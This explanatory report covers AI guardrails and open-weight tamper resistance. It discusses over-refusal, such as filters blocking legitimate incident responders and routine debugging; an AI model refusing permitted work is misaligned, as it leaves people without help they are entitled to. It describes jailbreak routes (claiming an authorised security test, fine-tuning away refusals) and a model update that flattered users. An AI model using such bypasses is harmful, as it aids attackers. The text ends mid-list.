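Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, seems to be uncommon for most users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters activated in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June 2026. Some of those sessions must have involved real misuse, so the share of harmless sessions affected was lower. In 2025, Anthropic found that an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

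These averages hide large differences between users. Someone who uses Fable to write business letters may never trigger a filter, while someone who investigates break-ins may trigger it all day. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both have to find a flaw, whether they want to exploit it or fix it. Chemical weapons are easier to filter because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making one.

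Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a stricter filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback but does not quantify it.

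Other evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions users who thought the model performed worse after the change. Sacks cited a developer who claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The letter in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team with an experience like Hugging Face's. These reports show that the problem is not limited to one incident, but not how common it is.

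Pliny also claims that guardrails make the model itself worse. Whether they do depends on the type of guardrail. Refusal training could affect other abilities because it changes the model's weights, while a filter does not change them. When Fable's filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This is a loss for that user, but it doesn't affect Fable's answers to other requests.

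According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 also had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model, and it still outscored OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark Anthropic reported. A model with heavy guardrails can therefore outperform its competitors. Comparisons between companies can't show much more than this about whether guardrails help or hurt performance, because the companies also differ in their data, computing power and training methods.

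### Verified access for security workers

Closed developers respond to over-refusal by giving vetted security workers a less restricted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos, many of them through Project Glasswing. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic plans to widen this access gradually. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme.

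Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, evidently had no exemption from the guardrails of the models it tried. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified-access programme afterwards. In the same article, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, points out that no frontier provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. She doesn't want providers to drop them, and recommends a self-hosted model as a backup.

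The programmes were built around organisations that companies select in advance, but nobody knows who will be attacked next. To help a new victim, a provider would have to verify its identity within hours, even on a weekend. Such fast verification can be hard. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos in June, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time and had to cut off everyone.

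That episode exposed another weakness, because vetted defenders lost Mythos along with everyone else. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies have it back after two weeks. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

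Verified access is the right kind of remedy because it eases restrictions for legitimate users but not for attackers. So far, however, it has reached too few defenders, and too slowly, to replace a model they run themselves.

### What it costs to get past a guardrail

Pliny's claim that someone always gets through has held up well, if taken literally. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

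But universal jailbreaks now take much more effort to find. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find one, and with a later generation of models they needed several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold increase between two models released six months apart.

The talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes this improvement to companies' investment in filters and additional training, not to smarter models. Robustness remains poor where companies have invested less. On one model, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

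In 2026, the institute found universal jailbreaks for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours to find and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's own documentation as summarised in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks before release.

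*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading released models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less, and costs across the four models varied by more than a hundredfold.

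The institute's few hours of expert work and FAR.AI's $14,000 may be consistent. OpenAI had repaired the flaws that the institute reported, and very few people have the skills of the institute's staff. FAR.AI's figure also covers only the attacks it tried. A cleverer method might cost less, and the methods it used might actually cost more.

An angry teenager or a small-time fraudster is unlikely to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak. A criminal gang could afford it, and a government could do so easily. Good guardrails therefore keep out many unskilled attackers and slow down skilled ones. The cost may also fall as automation improves. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute demonstrated an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

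Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic said some of the outputs Pliny posted had not come from Fable and the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but FAR.AI, which has no product to defend, failed to find a universal jailbreak within its budget.

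### Whether attackers switch models

FAR.AI's results make the second reason look stronger than the first. Someone who cannot get past Fable's guardrails can try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at a fraction of the cost, or download an open model and try to remove its refusals. Hugging Face's investigators switched models during an emergency and got what they needed, and an attacker could do the same.

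Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If so, an attacker who switches to an open model to avoid guardrails loses some capability. Open models trail by about four months, so a guardrail on the strongest model would delay attackers by roughly that long. On tasks that open models already do well, the guardrail causes almost no delay and mainly inconveniences legitimate users.

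The most informative case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, shortly before the interview. The company attributed it to GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations around the world and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

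Refusal training failed here because the attackers claimed to be doing defensive security tests, and no single request revealed their real purpose. Pliny compares this to hiring many builders for a pyramid with a secret chamber, where each builder's part looks innocent. John V makes the fair criticism that Pliny had predicted this kind of attack eleven months earlier and that Anthropic reacted only after it had happened.

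Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity, though late, in mid-September. Over about ten days, the company traced the campaign, banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. The pattern was visible only across many requests. No provider could have done this if the group had run an open model on its own machines.

GTG-1002 could have chosen an open model for that reason. It is a well-funded state group, the sort of experienced attacker that Pliny expects to switch at once, yet it stayed with Claude and risked discovery. Presumably Claude was better for its purposes than the open models of 2025. This reason for staying will weaken as the gap between Claude and open models narrows.

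The attackers' cover story also helps explain the refusals Hugging Face received eight months after the disclosure. If Claude had believed anyone who claimed to be a defender, it would have helped both Hugging Face and GTG-1002. A provider often can't tell from the text of a request whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so it has to check the sender's identity some other way.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

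Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable and Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official confirming that the order came from the Commerce Department. After receiving the order, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

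The government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

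Anthropic was thus defending itself with Pliny's point about switching. The bypass gave an attacker nothing that was not available elsewhere. This doesn't make the guardrail useless, because it was meant to restrict access to Fable's more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

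During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the filter in place for every user. If the model's weights had been open, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model or imposed the filter.

Withdrawal was a crude response because it took a product away from customers around the world over a flaw that seems to have been minor. Anthropic objected that recalling models for narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all releases across the industry, since every company's safeguards have such flaws. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

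Monitoring is also a problem for customers with sensitive data. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A company in Hugging Face's position, with stolen credentials in its logs, has good reason not to send those logs to anyone.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are a better basis for a decision than whether someone has got past a guardrail, since someone nearly always will. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion.

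## Whether safeguards can survive the release of the weights

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because it controlled every copy. OpenAI also controlled every copy of GPT-4o, and in April 2025 it went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released the same year. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over three million a month.

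People who download a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring of a hosted model, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals or add harmful abilities.

After an open model is released, one group may fine-tune it, another may compress it to run on smaller machines, and a third may build it into a product in a different country. According to Casper and colleagues, this makes it easier for a single participant to introduce a harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible for the damage.

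Only safeguards built into the weights reliably come with a downloaded model. How much protection they give depends on how well they withstand attempts to remove them.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside the weights withstands deliberate modification of the model. To measure it, researchers usually play the attacker. They fine-tune the model on harmful material, or change it in some other way, and test it at intervals. They need to track three quantities:

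- How much further training the safeguard withstands. Researchers count this in steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text), in tokens, in computing time or in dollars.
- How much harmful capability the attacker regains, ideally compared with a similar model that never had the safeguard.
- How much ordinary capability the model loses along the way. An attack that makes a model willing to discuss weapons but unable to reason has achieved little.

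A model's resistance to an attack can be defined as the number of steps the attack needs to succeed. Let H(t) be the model's score on harmful tasks after t steps, and U(t) its score on ordinary tasks. The attack succeeds at the smallest t for which H(t) has reached a chosen threshold and U(t) is still at least 90% of its starting value. The model's overall resistance is the fewest steps needed by any possible attack, because attackers can choose whichever works best. Researchers can only try the attacks they know about, so their estimates of overall resistance may be too high.

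*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. Under the worst attack that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, including the five that had extra defences.

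Without the limit on lost ability, some models looked even more harmful, but they had lost so much general ability that they might have been of little practical use to a criminal.

Independent testing matters because the inventors of a defence tend to report better results than others can reproduce. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences added after a model's main training withstand only several hundred steps of further training when a separate team attacks them.

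### Hiding a capability and never teaching it

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later, and the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests stays in the weights. An attacker only has to train the model to stop refusing, not teach it chemistry or biology, and a few harmful examples can be enough.

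Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating an attacker's modifications during training and adjusting the weights so that the safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to hold up under rigorous red-teaming. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did not use TAR as a comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Hossain and colleagues also broke the safeguards of 21 models, including one protected with TAR.

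Other methods target the knowledge itself. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model to scramble its internal processing whenever a forbidden topic comes up, so the model can seem not to know the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether protected models still contained dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The models treated with circuit breaking soon began answering questions about such threats again. They could not have learned the answers from the new text, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Models trained without the dangerous material did not improve.

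This result also matters to people with no bad intentions, because a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may remove a safeguard by accident and may not notice. Ordinary fine-tuning will not give a model dangerous knowledge that it never had.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main evidence for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes from the same study, a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full text for one model and filtered out material related to biological threats for the others.

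A language model produced the filter's list of key terms by extracting them from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

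The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

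The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on up to 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. They were the most resistant in every tampering test but one.

The researchers also tested an obvious gap in filtering: a filtered model could still answer correctly when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking closed this gap until they fine-tuned the model as well, and no combination of defences survived both attacks together. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and models that know a field could have the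 same advantage over models that don't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The study has other limits. Its models were small and not competitive with the best of their size, and a test of factual knowledge is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out an attack. The researchers also acknowledge that resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning provides limited protection, because someone able to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost.

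In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attack would cost about $50 and that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They base these figures on the computing time that the original team reported. A safeguard can therefore last ten times longer than its rivals and still be very cheap to remove.

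That price doesn't include the cost of getting suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it may be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Collecting dangerous material might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, so this barrier is plausible but untested.

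### What later studies found

Some later research supports filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove knowledge of it while keeping the rest of biology. Filtering out individual tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as discarding whole documents did, with less damage to knowledge of the rest of biology.

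Filtering worked better as the models grew, up to the largest size tested, 1.8 billion weights. At that size, a model filtered by token predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For a model filtered by document, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, and Deep Ignorance had reported a similar result. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger before it can learn to avoid it.

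Filtering does not always work, though. Casper and colleagues cite tests of gpt-oss in which one implementation was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models and often rely on filtering the training data to make them safer. The team trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and barely affected their other abilities. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of less than $80 even for the largest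 model.

Recovery did take more computing in larger models, at least three times as much at 3 billion weights as at 650 million. The team thinks the computing required could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models. The share of the original training that an attacker had to repeat also grew with size, which conflicts with what Rathi and Radford had found in language models. Nobody can yet say with confidence how well a filter would hold up in an open model with a trillion weights.

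Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the apparent resistance of the Deep Ignorance models depended on the attack's set-up and could almost vanish under a different one. Their experiment lasted only 293 steps, with three repetitions, so it can't settle how the models would compare over 10,000 steps, but it does give a good reason not to treat the original figure as a guarantee.

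Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the unwanted subject throughout pretraining, again using medicine as the stand-in. When they tested a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000. That is still cheap, although a shortage of suitable text might stop an attacker before the cost did.

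### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for propensities. Helping someone with a dangerous virus requires precise facts, which appear in a small part of the training text. Rudeness and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require special facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. This would explain why other teams that filtered out toxic text got disappointing results. Some of their models resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones.

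Biological knowledge also seems to separate fairly cleanly by topic. When Maiwald and colleagues removed material on only some families of viruses, their mid-sized models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. The models apparently could not infer the missing material from what remained.

Hacking skill is unlikely to separate so cleanly from ordinary programming skill. To find a security flaw in a program, a person has to understand how it manages memory, checks passwords and handles unexpected input, and a programmer needs the same understanding to write the program properly or repair it. A developer could remove accounts of past break-ins and examples of attack code from the training data, but a model that reads code well might reconstruct much of what was missing. Removing enough ordinary programming material to prevent this would ruin the model's ability to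 write code, which is one of its most useful abilities.

None of the filtering experiments above tested hacking, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. They also say researchers don't yet know how far dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data, which is the concern with code. If filtering fails for hacking, the timing is bad, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

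For now, developers who publish a model that is good at programming have to rely mainly on refusal training. Mistral's reported refusal rate for Mistral Large 4 applies only until someone modifies the model.

### Modified models in circulation

Developers have reported little effort to make their models tamper-resistant. In October 2025 Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of that year's most downloaded open-weight model families, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders could not tell.

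Removing safeguards has become common. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who helped lead the Deep Ignorance study, reported in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), that a keyword search on Hugging Face found some 7,000 models that people had deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

The count is rough because a search by name finds models that their makers advertise as unrestricted, whether or not they are, and misses any without such a label. It may include many variants of the same original. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models or what for. Some will have lawful reasons, such as writing violent fiction or analysing malicious code, and Hugging Face's own investigators have found refusals frustrating. The 7,000 models are good evidence that removing safeguards is routine, but they don't show how much harm results.

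The evidence of harm from image models is more direct. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, has observed that offenders still prefer open models for generating such images. Casper quotes its explanation that the models run offline on the offender's own device, where there are few if any opportunities to moderate content or detect a crime. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making this material.

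Offenders who make deepfakes choose open models partly because developers can't monitor how they are used. Prevention would have to come from the model itself, but Casper and colleagues examined image and video models that people often use for deepfakes and found only two whose documentation mentioned selecting training data for safety.

This shows that the misuse of open weights is more than hypothetical, but not that every open model causes comparable harm. Making an illegal image takes one person and a computer, whereas a biological attack would also take materials, equipment and practical skill.

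Modified models are also difficult to trace. Developers can build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into a model's weights or outputs, but common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. Mapping all of Hugging Face this way with current methods would require millions of comparisons and would still miss copies that people never upload.

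### Whether raising the cost is enough

Researchers who work on tamper resistance don't promise a permanent safeguard. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and hope only to make removing it sufficiently laborious. This standard is normal in security. A lock is worth buying even though a locksmith can open it, and guardrails on a hosted model can be worth having even though experts get past them.

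Open models stop being comparable to hosted ones once attackers share their results. If a jailbreak for Fable becomes popular, Anthropic has a good chance of noticing and can block it for everyone. When someone removes the safeguards from an open model and uploads the result, anyone can download it, and the developer can't repair those copies.

The cost of removing a safeguard has to deter the most determined person who is willing to share the modified model, not just the typical attacker. If removal costs $100,000 and 10,000 people want the modified model, they could split the cost at $10 each, or pay nothing if whoever funded the work gives the model away. Giving models away is customary, as the thousands of free models on Hugging Face show. A safeguard that someone can remove for under $100 is far too weak to deter that person.

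Still, the argument from sharing is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Removing refusals takes little money or specialist knowledge, and plenty of people enjoy doing it. Restoring filtered knowledge about biological weapons would take a dangerous dataset and probably someone who understands it. Few people have both, and a government or terrorist group that did the work might well keep the result to itself. But if one of them published the dataset or the retrained model, the safeguard would no longer stop anyone who had a copy.

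Attackers also have to remove the safeguards again from each new model. This hardly matters at present prices, but if tamper resistance improved a hundredfold, the newest open models would stay protected for longer. Hosting platforms can make modified copies somewhat harder to find by deleting them, though Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify the copies that break their rules. Anyone who downloads a stranger's modified model has to trust that the stranger hasn't hidden something harmful in it.

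Tamper resistance is therefore worth adding when it takes few resources, as filtering training data does. It also keeps honest users from removing a safeguard by accident, even if attackers can still remove it on purpose. On current evidence, though, it is not reliable enough to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it. This is one reason to test modified versions of a model before release.

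Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers and data holders may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore a dangerous ability. Their results give some support to controlling data, since the models needed examples from a particular viral family to perform well on that family. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so new restrictions would mainly protect data that scientists have yet to produce.

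## How much risk an open release adds

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls the concept central to many current risk analyses. A developer who cannot stop people from removing a model's safeguards has to ask what the model could do without them, and how much of that attackers can already do. Criminals broke into companies before language models existed, and they now have many models to choose from.

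### What belongs in the baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The expected harm from each kind of attack is roughly the number of people who attempt it, multiplied by the share who succeed and by the average damage of a success. A release can change all three. If the model is cheap, more people may attempt an attack, and if it is capable, more of them may succeed or take on bigger targets.

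The expected harm without the release is the baseline. It should count everything attackers could use if the developer held the model back:

- open models that others have already published, with or without their refusals
- closed models, allowing for the time and money it takes to get past their guardrails
- ordinary hacking tools, search engines, textbooks and hired experts
- models that other developers will soon publish in any case

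A new open model can add risk even when it is weaker than the best closed one, if the closed model's guardrails block attackers' requests and the open model's do not. This difference is easy to forget when a developer compares only the models' capabilities.

The marginal risk of a release also depends on how much it helps defenders. If it helps defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, expected harm falls and the marginal risk is negative. The signatories of the July letter in effect predict this when they call openness a path to security.

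Nobody can observe the world both with and without a release, so every figure for marginal risk is an estimate. Zhang warns that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline, which makes their results hard to compare.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year and 2% of them, or 20, succeed with existing tools. A developer then publishes a model that raises the success rate to 3%, or 30 attacks. The release adds 10 successful attacks a year.

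Four more releases follow, and each raises the rate by another percentage point:

| Invented example | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Added by this release | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 2% | 20 | | |
| Release 1 | 3% | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| Release 2 | 4% | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| Release 3 | 5% | 50 | 10 | 25% |
| Release 4 | 6% | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| Release 5 | 7% | 70 | 10 | 17% |

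Together the five releases raise the number of successful attacks from 20 a year to 70. But each developer who compares a new model with the one before sees an increase of only 10. The fifth release even looks the safest in percentage terms, because it adds the same 10 attacks to a larger total. Comparing every release with the attack rate on the same fixed date would show the full increase.

Risk doesn't have to accumulate like this. A model no better than its predecessor may add almost no risk, and defences may improve between releases and bring the success rate back down.

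The baseline is also a problem when several developers are about to publish similar models. Each can truthfully say that attackers will get such a model anyway, and so estimate its own marginal risk as near zero. Yet if all of them publish, there will be 10 more successful attacks a year than if all of them hold back. The estimate may be right for each developer, but a government setting a rule for all of them should use the combined figure. If only one rival is ready and will publish in four months, releasing now adds four months of harm, or about three successful attacks in the example.

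An average can also hide which attackers benefit. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attackers are novices with a 1% success rate and 100 are experts with an 11% success rate, so 9 novices and 11 experts succeed. If the model raises both rates by one percentage point, 18 novices and 12 experts succeed. A test on experts would find a negligible improvement, even though the model doubled the number of successful novices. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker's skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, among other details, before they test a model.

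Strong open models arrive in quick succession. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Comparing each model with the previous open one would have covered only about a month of progress each time.

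### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed ones, which limits how much new ability an open release can add. The lag also gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare. Several organisations have measured the lag in months by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of this gap in hacking. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with over ten years' experience, with five attempts per model at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one simulated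 company has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, combines the results of many tests into a single score. A rise of 400 points means the odds of solving a task are ten times higher (NIST, 2026). If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points lower would solve it about once in eleven tries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with earlier American models in both general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's estimate covers general ability across many benchmarks and is not specific to hacking.

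| Who measured it | Open model | Ability tested | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
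| Epoch AI | Leading open models | General ability | About 4 months |

Open models' lag in hacking seems to have narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence than its result for short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on. The team also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly smaller.

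How far an open model trails in ability depends on how quickly the frontier is moving, as well as on the lag in months. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open model four months behind could therefore have been much further below the frontier in May than one with the same lag a year earlier. The institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

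Open models are also cheaper, which could increase the number of attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that both GLM-5.2's capabilities and its low price worried security researchers. These figures are list prices for hosted models, and an attacker who wants privacy would have to pay for hardware instead.

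### GLM-5.3

An answer about the April jumps soon came with the release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, then published them.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) presents Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

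ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code into complete, working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. A second benchmark has 100 tasks in which a model must take full control of what an open-source program does next. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 managed this in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

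Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging marginal risk than comparing it with Mythos, because attackers could already download GLM-5.2 but had no open access to Mythos. GLM-5.2 had no successes and GLM-5.3 had four, which suggests that GLM-5.3 added an ability that earlier open models lacked, though four successes are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The researchers also used the model as an attacker might. One of them ran GLM-5.3 for a day on a private copy of a popular browser, supervising it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from publicly known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours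 of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests. Anthropic tested three ways around the refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 runs each:

- A cover story about an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time.
- A manipulation that Anthropic's own interface does not allow worked 92% of the time.
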